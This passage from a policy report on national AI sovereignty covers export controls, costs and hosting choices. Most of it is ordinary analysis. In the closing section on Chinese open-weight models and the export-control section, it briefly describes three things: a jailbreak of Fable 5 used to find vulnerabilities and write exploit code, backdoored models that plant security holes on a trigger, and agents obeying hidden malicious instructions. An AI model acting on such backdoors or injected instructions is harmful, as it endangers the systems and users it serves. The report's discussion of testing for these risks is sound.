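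Neither scheme directly covers a foreign government cutting off access to a model, as the United States did four months later. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme of a conference organised by the Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at the Swiss university EPFL, covers who can cut off access, as well as who controls the infrastructure and models, whose law applies, whose values the models reflect and who earns the money.

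In longer accounts from 2026, sovereignty means freedom of choice. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI. The report concludes that almost no country could control everything AI depends on, and instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies, reduces the ones it can, buys from several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching easier.

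Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all benefit from open markets, give money to both think tanks. The report discloses the donations and denies that they influenced its findings.

In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of governments, Belli and Bhinder define sovereignty as the capacity of "states and societies" to understand, develop, govern and benefit from digital systems. They list twelve things that make this possible, including energy, finance, cybersecurity and a role in setting technical standards. No country is likely to be strong in all twelve, so the list is more useful for finding a country's weaknesses than for judging whether it is sovereign. They also argue that systems that work together easily are most valuable when partners don't fully trust each other, because they let either side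 leave.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) distinguishes between control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train leading models at home, and the right to set national rules. A government can pursue any of these without the others. Antigua and Barbuda, for instance, could write strict rules for medical chatbots without building a data centre.

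How a government defines AI sovereignty affects what it buys. A rented foreign model with a tested replacement is probably safer than a national model that only two engineers know how to maintain.

### A health ministry's records

Loefstrand's tests are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a country of five million people keeps its patient records with an American cloud company, and doctors use the company's AI system to summarise them.

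To have visibility, the health ministry would need a log of everyone who opened a record, including the company's engineers, and a way to check that the log was complete. Foreign law may also limit visibility. C4DT cites the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities demand data that a company controls, even if the servers are in another country. A court may forbid the company to tell its customer about the demand.

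A contractual ban isn't enough to stop the company from training models on the records, because it creates no technical barrier. If the ministry encrypts the records and keeps the keys, the company can't read the files it stores. But an AI system ordinarily can't summarise an encrypted record, so somebody has to decrypt it first. The ministry could summarise the records with an open-weight model on its own machines, or accept that readable records will pass through the company's machines.

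Reversibility takes the most work. At 20 megabytes per patient, the records come to 100 terabytes, which would take just over nine days to copy on a one-gigabit-per-second line. Replacing the software for prescriptions and appointments could take many months. The ministry could test its readiness once a year by restoring a copy with a second supplier and running one clinic from it for a day.

Suppose parliament orders the company to keep the records inside the country and changes nothing else. The table shows how much this would help.

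| Event | Does local storage alone help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company engineer abroad opens a patient's file | No, because the engineer can log in remotely | Encryption with keys that only the ministry holds |
| An American court demands records | Little, if the company is American | The ministry's own keys, or a local operator |
| The company breaks local privacy law | Yes, because a local court can reach the servers | A contract under local law |
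| The undersea internet cable breaks | Yes, if the software also runs locally | A second cable or a satellite link |
| The company doubles its price | No | A rehearsed move to another supplier |
| A hurricane destroys the data centre | No, and it does harm if this was the only copy | An encrypted copy abroad |

Loefstrand was therefore right that local storage can be largely symbolic, but location matters more than the three tests suggest. According to Stauffacher, attacks on large commercial data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A ministry that stored its records in those data centres could have had to close its clinics even if it held all the encryption keys. A second copy at home would have helped that ministry, but a country under attack would need a copy abroad.

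### Which layers can a small country hold?

Writers often describe AI as a stack in which each layer depends on others. Chips need electricity, for example, and models need chips to run on. Tanner and colleagues rate China as a leader in every layer and the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs, which include minerals and energy. European Union member states lead in every layer except computer hardware. The table shows roughly who holds each layer and what a small state could aim for.

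| Layer | Who controls most of it | What a small state could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Governments and power companies in each country | A reliable supply for a modest data centre |
| Chips | American designers, Asian factories, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | Chips it has bought, subject to foreign export rules |
| Data centres | Large cloud companies, mostly American or Chinese | A government data centre or a share in a regional one |
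| Models | American and Chinese developers | Downloaded copies, fine-tuned for local use |
| Data | Technology companies for web text, governments for official records | Official records and collections in local languages |
| Skills | Employers in a handful of technology hubs | A team that can test, run and replace systems |
| Rules | Each state at home, with large markets influencing the rest | Its own laws and purchasing rules |

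Control over energy is less useful to a country that doesn't have enough of it. Stauffacher warns that data centres may compete with efforts to connect homes to the grid. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts day and night uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours a year. In a country where the average person uses 500 kilowatt-hours a year, that is about what 350,000 people use.

The difference between owning and renting chips is greatest in an emergency. Chips in a government's own building keep working after the manufacturer stops selling to that country, though they slowly become outdated, whereas rented chips can become unavailable the same day.

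Downloading a model gives a country some of the independence that comes from training one. C4DT calls the realistic goal "operational leverage", which means being able to run models on domestic machines, check how they behave, choose between them and avoid being cut off from abroad. A downloaded model still reflects its developer's choices, such as which medical questions it refuses to answer. Fine-tuning can change some of these, and local testers can look for others. Switzerland's Apertus is easier for outsiders to examine than most open models, because its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights.

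A country that uses open models still depends on whoever supplies the computing power. Belli and Bhinder warn that open models can leave countries dependent if a few companies still control the cloud. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented American servers can change the model fairly easily, but it loses the service if the server company withdraws.

Skilled staff are probably the best place for a small state to start, because every other layer needs them. Stauffacher notes that donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers. A small team could also write purchasing rules, such as requiring every health system to let the ministry export its records in a common format. A government has more influence over a company that wants its contract, whereas a company might leave a tiny market rather than obey a law that covers all its customers.

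Some countries can bargain because they supply one layer that others need. Tanner and colleagues list South Africa and Indonesia as leaders in physical inputs. The chip supply chain gives the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan similar leverage, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A small island country without minerals or chip factories has nothing comparable to withhold, so it has more reason to join a regional group.

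### The American export controls of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defending computer systems.

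Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

The government gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

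Foreign customers had little reason to expect the order, which treated remote use of a model as an export. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners everywhere, although one of the two legal grounds it cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it.

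The immediate harm to most countries was probably small. AI Frontiers argued during the ban that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and open models were only months behind. The loss mattered more for cyberdefence, because the best models can find weaknesses before attackers do. Low-income countries probably lost even less than Europe, because few people there use chatbots. But some companies depended heavily on the models, and Legion alleged that losing them had significantly affected its business.

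Switching to another American supplier would have offered only partial protection. On the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI began releasing its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A ministry running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines could have carried on as before. The order also exposed a weakness in Loefstrand's test of reversibility, which sets no time limit, even though a nine-day transfer of records would be of little use to a hospital with 90 minutes' notice.

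The political reaction was much stronger. French President Emmanuel Macron called the American response "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to Grenada Chronicle. The United Kingdom and the European Union lobbied for exemptions (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*). The suspension revived discussion of sovereign AI in India as well (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*).

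Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compared the June 2026 order with the leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. The Obama administration responded to the leaks with new safeguards, but distrust lasted for years, and the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry fears that the order will have a similar effect on American AI exports. According to Kerry, some 46 governments were funding about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. Many of these plans must have predated the order, so it may have strengthened a movement that already existed.

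For countries that want to build their own data centres, an American rule on chips may matter more. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule cites the risk that buyers will divert the chips. It also restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to evade existing restrictions, while still promoting American technology abroad.

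The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to qualifying buyers with American headquarters. If a Thai university and an American cloud company both wanted to build a data centre in Bangkok, the university's supplier would need a licence and the cloud company's might not. The US government may approve most applications, but the rule still makes it easier for Thailand to host an American-owned data centre than to own one itself, which is the opposite of what speakers in Bangkok had recommended nine months earlier.

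### Is dependence a form of colonisation?

Critics who speak of "digital colonisation", as delegates did in Bangkok, argue that fees go abroad, foreign companies extract data and customers find it increasingly hard to leave.

Lower-middle-income countries bought only about $170 million of American cloud services in 2023, according to World Bank figures. Current spending is probably much higher, because the trade statistics are incomplete and AI use has grown quickly since then. C4DT describes businesses in 2026 using up their annual AI budgets within months, even though the price per token had fallen.

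A country can still gain when it pays a foreign company. If a hospital pays $1,000 for software that saves it $5,000 in staff time, the country gains even though the $1,000 goes abroad. The complaint is more persuasive when buyers have no alternative and the seller can raise the price until it takes most of the gain.

The evidence on data is also mixed. AI developers have collected huge amounts of text without asking the people who wrote it, but much of it came from rich countries. English dominates, and speakers of many smaller languages complain that models are trained on too little text in their languages. The division of profits resembles colonial trade more closely, since people everywhere supplied the text and most of the companies that earn money from it are American or Chinese. The risk of extraction is greater with records that aren't on the web, such as medical scans, because a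 poor country may sell them cheaply before it knows their value.

People can leave a chatbot much more easily than a cloud service. Within weeks of its release, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). European governments have not yet built American AI models into their work as deeply as cloud services, according to AI Frontiers. That could change as offices connect AI to their email, files and payment systems, so planning an exit is easiest before they do.

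Companies depend on foreign customers as well. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) argued that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depended on worldwide adoption of their best models. Both companies also need a great deal of computing power, and by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month to rent it, according to AI Frontiers. Countries with large markets or spare electricity can use these needs to bargain, but Malawi has neither and can't do so alone.

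The comparison with colonial rule fails mainly because countries can consent to or refuse the technology. A colony could not refuse to trade or choose another partner, whereas a ministry can turn down an American model, download a Chinese one or do without. The June order was closer to colonial practice because a foreign government decided for users around the world without consulting them, but it cut off Americans too. For most countries, "dependence" is more accurate. It also covers reliance on China, which could grow if a country tries to move away from American suppliers.

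### The case against AI sovereignty

A country that tries to depend less on foreign AI may waste money. Tanner and colleagues warn that national systems may perform worse than foreign ones and leave governments with "stranded or underused investment". About 135 projects are under way, so several countries are probably paying to solve the same problems.

Stauffacher argues that countries should adapt open models rather than duplicate them. Fine-tuning for local languages, laws, farming and health would deliver most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost, and neighbouring countries could share computing power. This is a good reply to the criticism that every country is building its own large model, but it does not justify a data centre with no customers. Some duplication is still worth paying for as a backup, like a hospital's generator. A ministry would have to use its backup model regularly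 to be sure it works, just as a hospital has to test its generator.

Governments can also use sovereignty to justify protectionism. A government might require schools to buy local software and then award the contract to a minister's friend. Local companies with no foreign competitors have less reason to improve, and pupils would have to use whatever they produced. Supporters can reply that a temporary preference gives new companies time to learn, but companies that benefit from it usually lobby to keep it.

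A fairer policy would set the same conditions for every bidder, such as access to logs, control of encryption keys and a tested way to leave the supplier. A school can be as locked in to a supplier in its own capital as to one in California. These conditions would also expose weak offers from local companies, including those whose executives called for sovereignty in Bangkok.

Foreign companies and governments have adopted the word too. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told Asia-Pacific governments that American export packages would give them "the AI sovereignty" they demanded. This offer can be consistent with sovereignty, although *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (Omaar, 2025) noted that it might seem paradoxical, since the term usually refers to avoiding foreign control. A country that buys American chips, installs them in its own building and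 runs an open-weight model on them gains real control, but it will need American permission to buy more chips.

A buyer could test a "sovereign" product by disconnecting it from the supplier for a week. If the product stopped working because it could not reach a licence server abroad, the buyer would know that the supplier could switch it off. The buyer would also learn whether local staff could fix ordinary faults.

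A more serious danger is that a government will use its new control against its own citizens. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign systems can become tools of "digital authoritarianism", and they trace China's version of sovereignty to its restrictions on foreign websites and its control over public opinion. The health ministry in the earlier example could pass all of Loefstrand's tests and still let the police search patient records for people with HIV. Patients might even have been safer when a foreign company held the keys and could refuse the police access.

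Belli and Bhinder partly answer this by including societies as well as states in their definition. They also cite a 1983 German court ruling that gave individuals the right to know who collects data about them and why. In the ministry's case, this principle could mean that patients can see who has opened their records and the police need a judge's permission. But such protections require independent courts. If a government already ignores its courts, giving it more control over data and AI is likely to make matters worse.

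The remaining objection is that sovereign AI will make it harder for countries to agree on safety. A government that has spent heavily to catch up may not want to accept limits, and dozens of national rules could leave a dangerous system covered by none of them. Stauffacher thinks reluctance to accept limits comes mostly from the ambition to train leading models, which few developing countries have. A government that builds a data centre for health records has no obvious reason to oppose safety rules.

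Stauffacher proposes binding international rules only for extreme risks, such as losing control of the most advanced systems or using them to make biological weapons. Countries would decide everything else for themselves. The proposal follows the example of banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system and left most other rules to each country. For AI, the rules would apply to systems with exceptional capabilities whose training took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, ten to a hundred times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. A small model that a country fine-tuned for its farmers would be far below the threshold.

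Poorer countries that accepted the rules would get access to shared computing power and help adapting open models. Stauffacher compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, but admits that many developing countries think the promise was poorly kept. These countries would have good reason to ask for funded access before signing.

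Open-weight models create a harder problem for this bargain. The US government could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. This protects a health ministry from a sudden cut-off, but it also means no government could withdraw a model that turned out to help people make biological weapons. Stauffacher wants the same safety rules for open and closed models, but the main checks on open ones would have to happen before the developer publishes the weights. Small states that rely on open models therefore have a strong interest in who does those checks, because a refusal to publish would cut off their supply as well.

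## What does it cost a country to build, adapt or rent AI?

A country can adapt a small AI model for about $1,000 in computing costs, while training a large one from scratch takes more than $10 million in computing. Staff, data and daily use often cost more than the computing.

In Bangkok, Sebastian Werner of Thoughtworks argued that developing countries need not compete with the general-purpose models of the large technology companies, The American Bazaar reported. He recommended the cheaper course of building models for particular domains on open-source foundations. An agriculture ministry, for example, could train an open-weight model on its own advice about pests and soils, and the model would not need to do well at unrelated tasks.

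Werner's first step was to "own and host your models, pre-train and fine-tune them". The costs of these activities differ widely. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and few countries can afford it for a large model. Werner may have meant continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished model on billions more tokens in a language such as Khmer. Werner also said that countries only have a chance of "catching up" if they do the work themselves. That is plausible for engineers' skills, but building a pest adviser on somebody else's model won't help a country catch up with the companies that make the leading models.

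### Four routes

| Route | What the country pays for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rent access to a model | A fee per token or per user | The supplier raises the price or withdraws the service |
| Host an open-weight model | Chips, electricity and a few engineers | The chips cost the same when nobody uses them |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Hosting, plus training data and short training runs | A newer general model overtakes it |
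| Train from scratch | Thousands of chips, a research team and trillions of tokens | The model is outdated soon after release |

The choice between renting and hosting depends mainly on how many people will use the system. Suppose a typical question takes 200 tokens and the answer 500. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 is $1.25 per million tokens read, half the figure that Somide used, and $10 per million written, so each exchange costs about half a cent. A server with eight advanced chips, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, costs about $210,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. The server is cheaper than renting above roughly 110,000 exchanges a day. A national tax office might handle that many in filing season, but a district council would not.

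The $3 is a round figure for a chip in the same class as Nvidia's H100. Actual rents depend on the supplier, contract length and demand, and all the computing costs below would change in proportion. Small users have cheaper options than a rented server, such as running a small open-weight model on an ordinary workstation. Renting is also less attractive for languages that need more tokens for the same text.

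### How much computing does training take?

A simple rule gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the rule counts only that fraction.

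An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is a reasonable estimate.

By this rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of new text takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹⁰), or 4.8 × 10²⁰, operations. One chip would need 1.2 million seconds, or about 330 hours, at a cost of about $1,000. A developer would normally spread the work over several chips, because training needs far more memory than running the finished model. Eight chips would take just under two days and cost about the same.

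Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Switzerland's larger Apertus model, takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. That costs about $13 million, roughly 13,000 times as much as the smaller job. On 4,096 chips, it would take about six and a half weeks.

Many useful adaptations are smaller still. Ten billion tokens is far more text than most ministries have, and more than exists online in many languages. Fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, perhaps several years of a ministry's answered letters, would take one chip about 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

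### What the rule leaves out

Computing is only part of a project's cost. People also have to find the letters, remove names and addresses, throw out wrong answers and check the finished model. At the Latin American salary of $30,000 a year mentioned earlier, ten engineers would cost $300,000 a year, or 300 times as much as the 330-hour training run. At American salaries, they would cost $1.5 million a year.

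New data can also cost more than the chips. One translator would need about five months to produce a set of sentence pairs like the one that improved machine translation of Manipuri. Translators could not produce ten billion tokens, because at 25 tokens a sentence and 200 sentences a day, one person would need two million working days. Almost all of that text has to exist already.

Failed runs also add to the cost. Developers try several mixtures of data and several settings, usually on small models first, and large runs stop when chips or network links break. The Apertus team estimated that training its 70-billion-parameter model would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours, twice the figure from the rule, and would cost about $27 million at $3 an hour, not counting abandoned experiments.

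A country pays to serve users for as long as the service runs. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, but chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text because they keep fetching parameters from memory. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and a million people each have five 700-token exchanges a day, an 8-billion-parameter model would keep six or seven chips busy around the clock and cost about $170,000 a year. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 57 chips and cost about $1.5 million a year. Real services also need spare capacity because people ask more questions during the day than at night.

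For the small model, a year of answering questions costs about 170 times as much as the training run. A government that budgets only for building a model will have no money left to run it. By the same calculation, small models make more sense for narrow jobs, which is a better argument for Werner's advice than the hope of catching up.

### Renting for five million people: Thailand

Thailand, which hosted the summit, chose to rent. Its TH-AI Passport gives citizens aged 15 and over access to commercial AI tools and lessons in how to use them. The government had planned to spend 1,621 million baht on access for five million people, or about 324 baht (roughly $10) each. The plan caused controversy before anyone had logged in, according to The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026).

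The case for the scheme was that Thais were behind in using AI. The digital ministry cited Microsoft data showing that 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 17.8% worldwide and 63.4% in Singapore, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026). The minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, argued that the best investment was in people rather than tools. Faced with opposition scrutiny and a possible complaint to the anti-corruption commission, he said people might not like the scheme but it was legal, according to Bangkokbiznews' *TH-AI Passport แรง! ทะลุ 3 แสน 'ไชยชนก’ ลั่นไม่ถูกใจแต่ถูกกฎหมาย* (2026).

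The 324 baht figure is out of date because the government changed the contract before the service opened on 31 August. The original contract set a fixed sum, which the company could claim only after five million people had logged in, with a penalty for any shortfall. According to Bangkokbiznews' explanation of the pay-per-use formula (2026), the state now pays for each active user, and the ministry says the attorney general's office reviewed this arrangement. The rate is 24.6951 baht a month per user, or about 77 US cents at 32 baht to the dollar.

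If five million people were active every month for a year, the service would cost 1,482 million baht, only about 9% less than the original budget. Nearly all the possible savings therefore come from people not using it. That protects taxpayers if the scheme fails, but Thailand would still be left behind.

The state pays only for active users, meaning those at the "Innovator" level who use the service at least once that month. This level gives access to the more powerful models. People who join in the first three months get it free for 30 days, then must earn 100 points a month from lessons to keep it. Anyone who registers after 30 November 2026 starts as a "Beginner" and must earn the points first. The rule gives people a reason to study, but someone who needs AI for work and has no time for lessons will lose access to the best models.

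By 11 September, 1.52 million people had registered and entered 8.72 million prompts, according to Post Today's September update on the scheme (2026). That is fewer than six prompts per person in 12 days. Daily use seems to have fallen after the opening. RYT9's *ดีอี โชว์ยอดลงทละเบียน TH-AI Passport 1.47 ล้านคน* (2026) gave a total of just over 4 million prompts by 3 September, or about a million a day, compared with an average of about 590,000 a day over the next eight days. Users had earned 139,519 certificates for finishing a whole course, about one for every 11 people registered.

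The bill depends on the number of active users, but three days after the opening the government's digital economy office had no count to publish and said that the contractor had given no reason, according to Thai PBS's *เปิดใช้งาน 3 วัน "TH-AI Passport" ไม่ได้แจ้งยอด "Active user"* (2026). The office then pressed the company to finish a dashboard. The figures of 12 September still covered registrations, prompts, lessons and certificates but not active users. If everyone registered had been active, the state would have owed about 37.5 million baht for the month. A government that pays by use needs to measure that use itself, or at least have the right to inspect the supplier's measurements.

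The price makes sense if most people use the service lightly, even though a personal subscription to a leading chatbot typically costs about $20 a month. At the GPT-5 prices above, 77 cents buys about 147 short exchanges a month, while registered users were averaging about 14. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would cost the contractor over four times what the state pays, and making images and video costs even more. The contractor therefore profits most from people who log in once and leave, so the contract should specify how much use each person is entitled to.

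Hosting might have been cheaper for plain text. If the exchanges were short, eight chips running a 70-billion-parameter model could handle the scheme's average of about 727,000 prompts a day. Four times as many chips, to cover busy hours, would cost about $870,000 (28 million baht) for a year. But that would pay for only one mid-sized model, with no staff, courses, image tools or help desk. The Passport offers 96 courses and over 30 models from more than 14 developers, including GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Bangkokbiznews' preview of the scheme (2026).

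The list also includes Pathumma, a Thai language model that runs inside Thailand on Nvidia technology. Offering it alongside foreign models is sensible, because users would have other models if one foreign developer withdrew, and Pathumma would keep running even if all the foreign models disappeared. Users would still depend on the company that runs the platform, and on the Google, Microsoft or Apple account they need to register.

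The ministry says the scheme stores registration, learning and usage data in Thailand. Prompts can go abroad, but software first detects and masks personal details, and the AI companies may not keep the prompts or train on them. In the terms Mikael Loefstrand used in Bangkok, masking is a technical barrier, while the other protections are promises. But masking can remove a patient's name from a question and still leave a rare disease, a village and an age, which may be enough to identify the person.

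### Adapting and building: Singapore, India and Switzerland

Singapore has tried both building and adapting. In December 2023 it announced a programme worth S$70 million, about US$52 million, to develop language models for South-East Asia. AI Singapore, the state-backed group behind the SEA-LION models, trained its first versions from scratch. The larger had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the rule, that training takes about 29,000 hours on an H100 and costs less than $90,000, though it took longer on the older chips of the time. The programme's budget was hundreds of times larger because it also paid for people, data, testing and later models.

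AI Singapore then switched to building newer versions on open-weight models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore is rich and has good engineers, but it still decided that it could get further by starting from somebody else's work. The tests of Burmese described earlier support that decision, since further training on South-East Asian languages brought larger gains than a bigger model did.

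India can afford to try several routes at once. Tanner and colleagues group it with Japan and the United Kingdom as countries with strengths in several, but not all, layers of AI. In 2025 the start-up Sarvam adapted a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to Indian languages. Critics mocked the adapted model for drawing only a few hundred downloads in its first days. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because most people reach a model through an app, but the episode showed that a national model does not automatically attract users.

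The Indian government chose Sarvam to train a model from scratch and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The promised chip time comes to about 18 million chip-hours, worth about $54 million at $3 an hour. A country with hundreds of millions of potential users can keep the cost per user low. At one dollar per user, India would cover the chips by reaching about 4% of its people, while Bhutan's entire population would be too small to cover them.

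Switzerland is small but rich, and it already had Alps, a public supercomputer with over 10,000 advanced chips. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its training text covered over 1,000 languages. At its release, Apertus did well against other fully open models but was behind the best commercial ones.

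That would be a poor result for a commercial product, but the developers also wanted the model to be open. A hospital can check whether the model's sources were lawful, and other countries can use the published data and methods without paying for them again. One fully open model may be worth more to small states than ten closed national ones, as long as someone keeps funding new versions.

### Sharing the chips

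India also subsidises computing for others. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of about 103.7 billion rupees (around $1.25 billion at the time). By late 2025 the mission had secured about 38,000 chips from private data-centre companies and was offering them to start-ups, universities and researchers for an average of about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. At that rate, the 330-hour job costs a university less than $300.

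This arrangement avoids much of the risk of an empty national data centre, because the companies own the buildings and can sell spare computing time to other customers. But someone has to decide who gets the subsidised hours. A large start-up can use in an afternoon what a small language project needs for a year, so a fair scheme would reserve some time for small applicants. Subsidising chips also doesn't address the shortage of engineers.

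African countries have less public money to spend on AI. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced a plan to install Nvidia chips in South Africa first and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Local chips can shorten delays and keep sensitive data on the continent. Using them will not necessarily be cheap, because a private company has to recover its costs. A researcher in Malawi would also still have to send data to another country.

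Governments could combine the two approaches by jointly buying computing time from such a company and giving it to their universities. Ten countries that each paid $300,000 a year could buy a million chip-hours a year at $3 an hour. That is enough for about 3,000 of the 330-hour jobs but less than a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter run, so shared computing at this scale is better suited to adapting models than to training a large one.

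### Do adapted models still beat the best general ones?

A ministry that adapts a model risks a better general model appearing before the work is done. The evidence for local models is already becoming outdated. The Tibetan centre's internal test dates from 2025, and general models have improved a lot since then. Developers also often compare an adapted model only with others of the same size. Beating those models shows that the training worked, but a clinic choosing a system needs to know whether the adapted model beats the best one it can rent.

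A small adapted model probably does worse than the leading general models of late 2026 at difficult reasoning in a language with plenty of text, such as Hindi or Thai. Its local knowledge is also less of an advantage than it used to be, because a system can look up facts such as a district's clinic hours and put them in a general model's prompt. With this method, called retrieval, an official can correct the hours in a table and get correct answers the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old hours until someone retrains it.

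Adapted models are more likely to be worthwhile where the general model was trained on little text in the language, as with Tagin or Santali, or where the job is narrow and repetitive. For example, a small model can sort 100,000 complaints a day by department, running in the ministry's own building without an internet connection and at a predictable cost. Fine-tuning can also teach a format or style, such as the wording of a legal notice, that is tedious to explain in every prompt.

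The practical order is therefore to test a rented general model first, then add retrieval, and fine-tune only if the answers are still not good enough. For records that can't leave its premises, the ministry should instead begin with an open-weight model. In either case, its own test questions are the most valuable thing it can make, because it can use them to judge each new model in a day, whereas a fine-tuned model may be useful for only a year.

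### Chinese open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so following advice to host or adapt a model often means using a Chinese one. Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen shows that this choice is no longer limited to countries short of money.

The weights are usually free to download, and users pay only for computing. Many hosting companies, including some outside China, can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price. Anyone who runs the largest models alone saves less. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill a thousand gigabytes, so it takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. At $3 an hour each, those chips cost over $340,000 a year, however little they are used. A small ministry would do better with one of the smaller Qwen models, which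 fit on a single chip.

A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to China, and it can block the machines' outside connections to make sure. The fear that China will read the data is therefore mostly misplaced for downloaded models. People who raise security objections often confuse this with using DeepSeek's own app, which sends questions to a Chinese company that has to obey Chinese law.

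The worry about hidden behaviour is more serious. A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, and then to write code with a security hole. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such planted behaviour could survive later safety training, so fine-tuning a model may not remove it. Nobody can find the trigger just by reading a model's billions of weights. American and European models carry the same risk, though a government may reasonably think one country more likely than another to plant something.

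Ordinary weaknesses may matter more than sabotage. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. Agents using one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. The center had an interest in the result, and newer models may do better, but an office can test an agent itself by planting harmless instructions in its own documents.

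Political bias is easier to detect. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and models trained under them may avoid or slant answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model in 2025 to answer questions on these topics. This bias hardly affects a system that sorts complaints about water pumps, but it is a good reason not to use an unmodified model to teach history.

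How much this matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. A tool that drafts replies for a clerk to read can do limited damage, while one that writes code for the power grid could do a great deal. A government could accept Chinese models for clerical drafting but require stricter testing, or a model with published training data such as Apertus, for critical infrastructure.

Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best models, or the US government might penalise countries that use them. A downloaded copy would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models. The best protection is the low cost of adapting another model. A ministry that has kept its training data and test questions can repeat the 330-hour job on an American, French or Swiss model for another $1,000 or so of computing and a few weeks of its engineers' time, whereas one that has kept only the finished model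 would have to start again.

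## What became of the summit's policy document?

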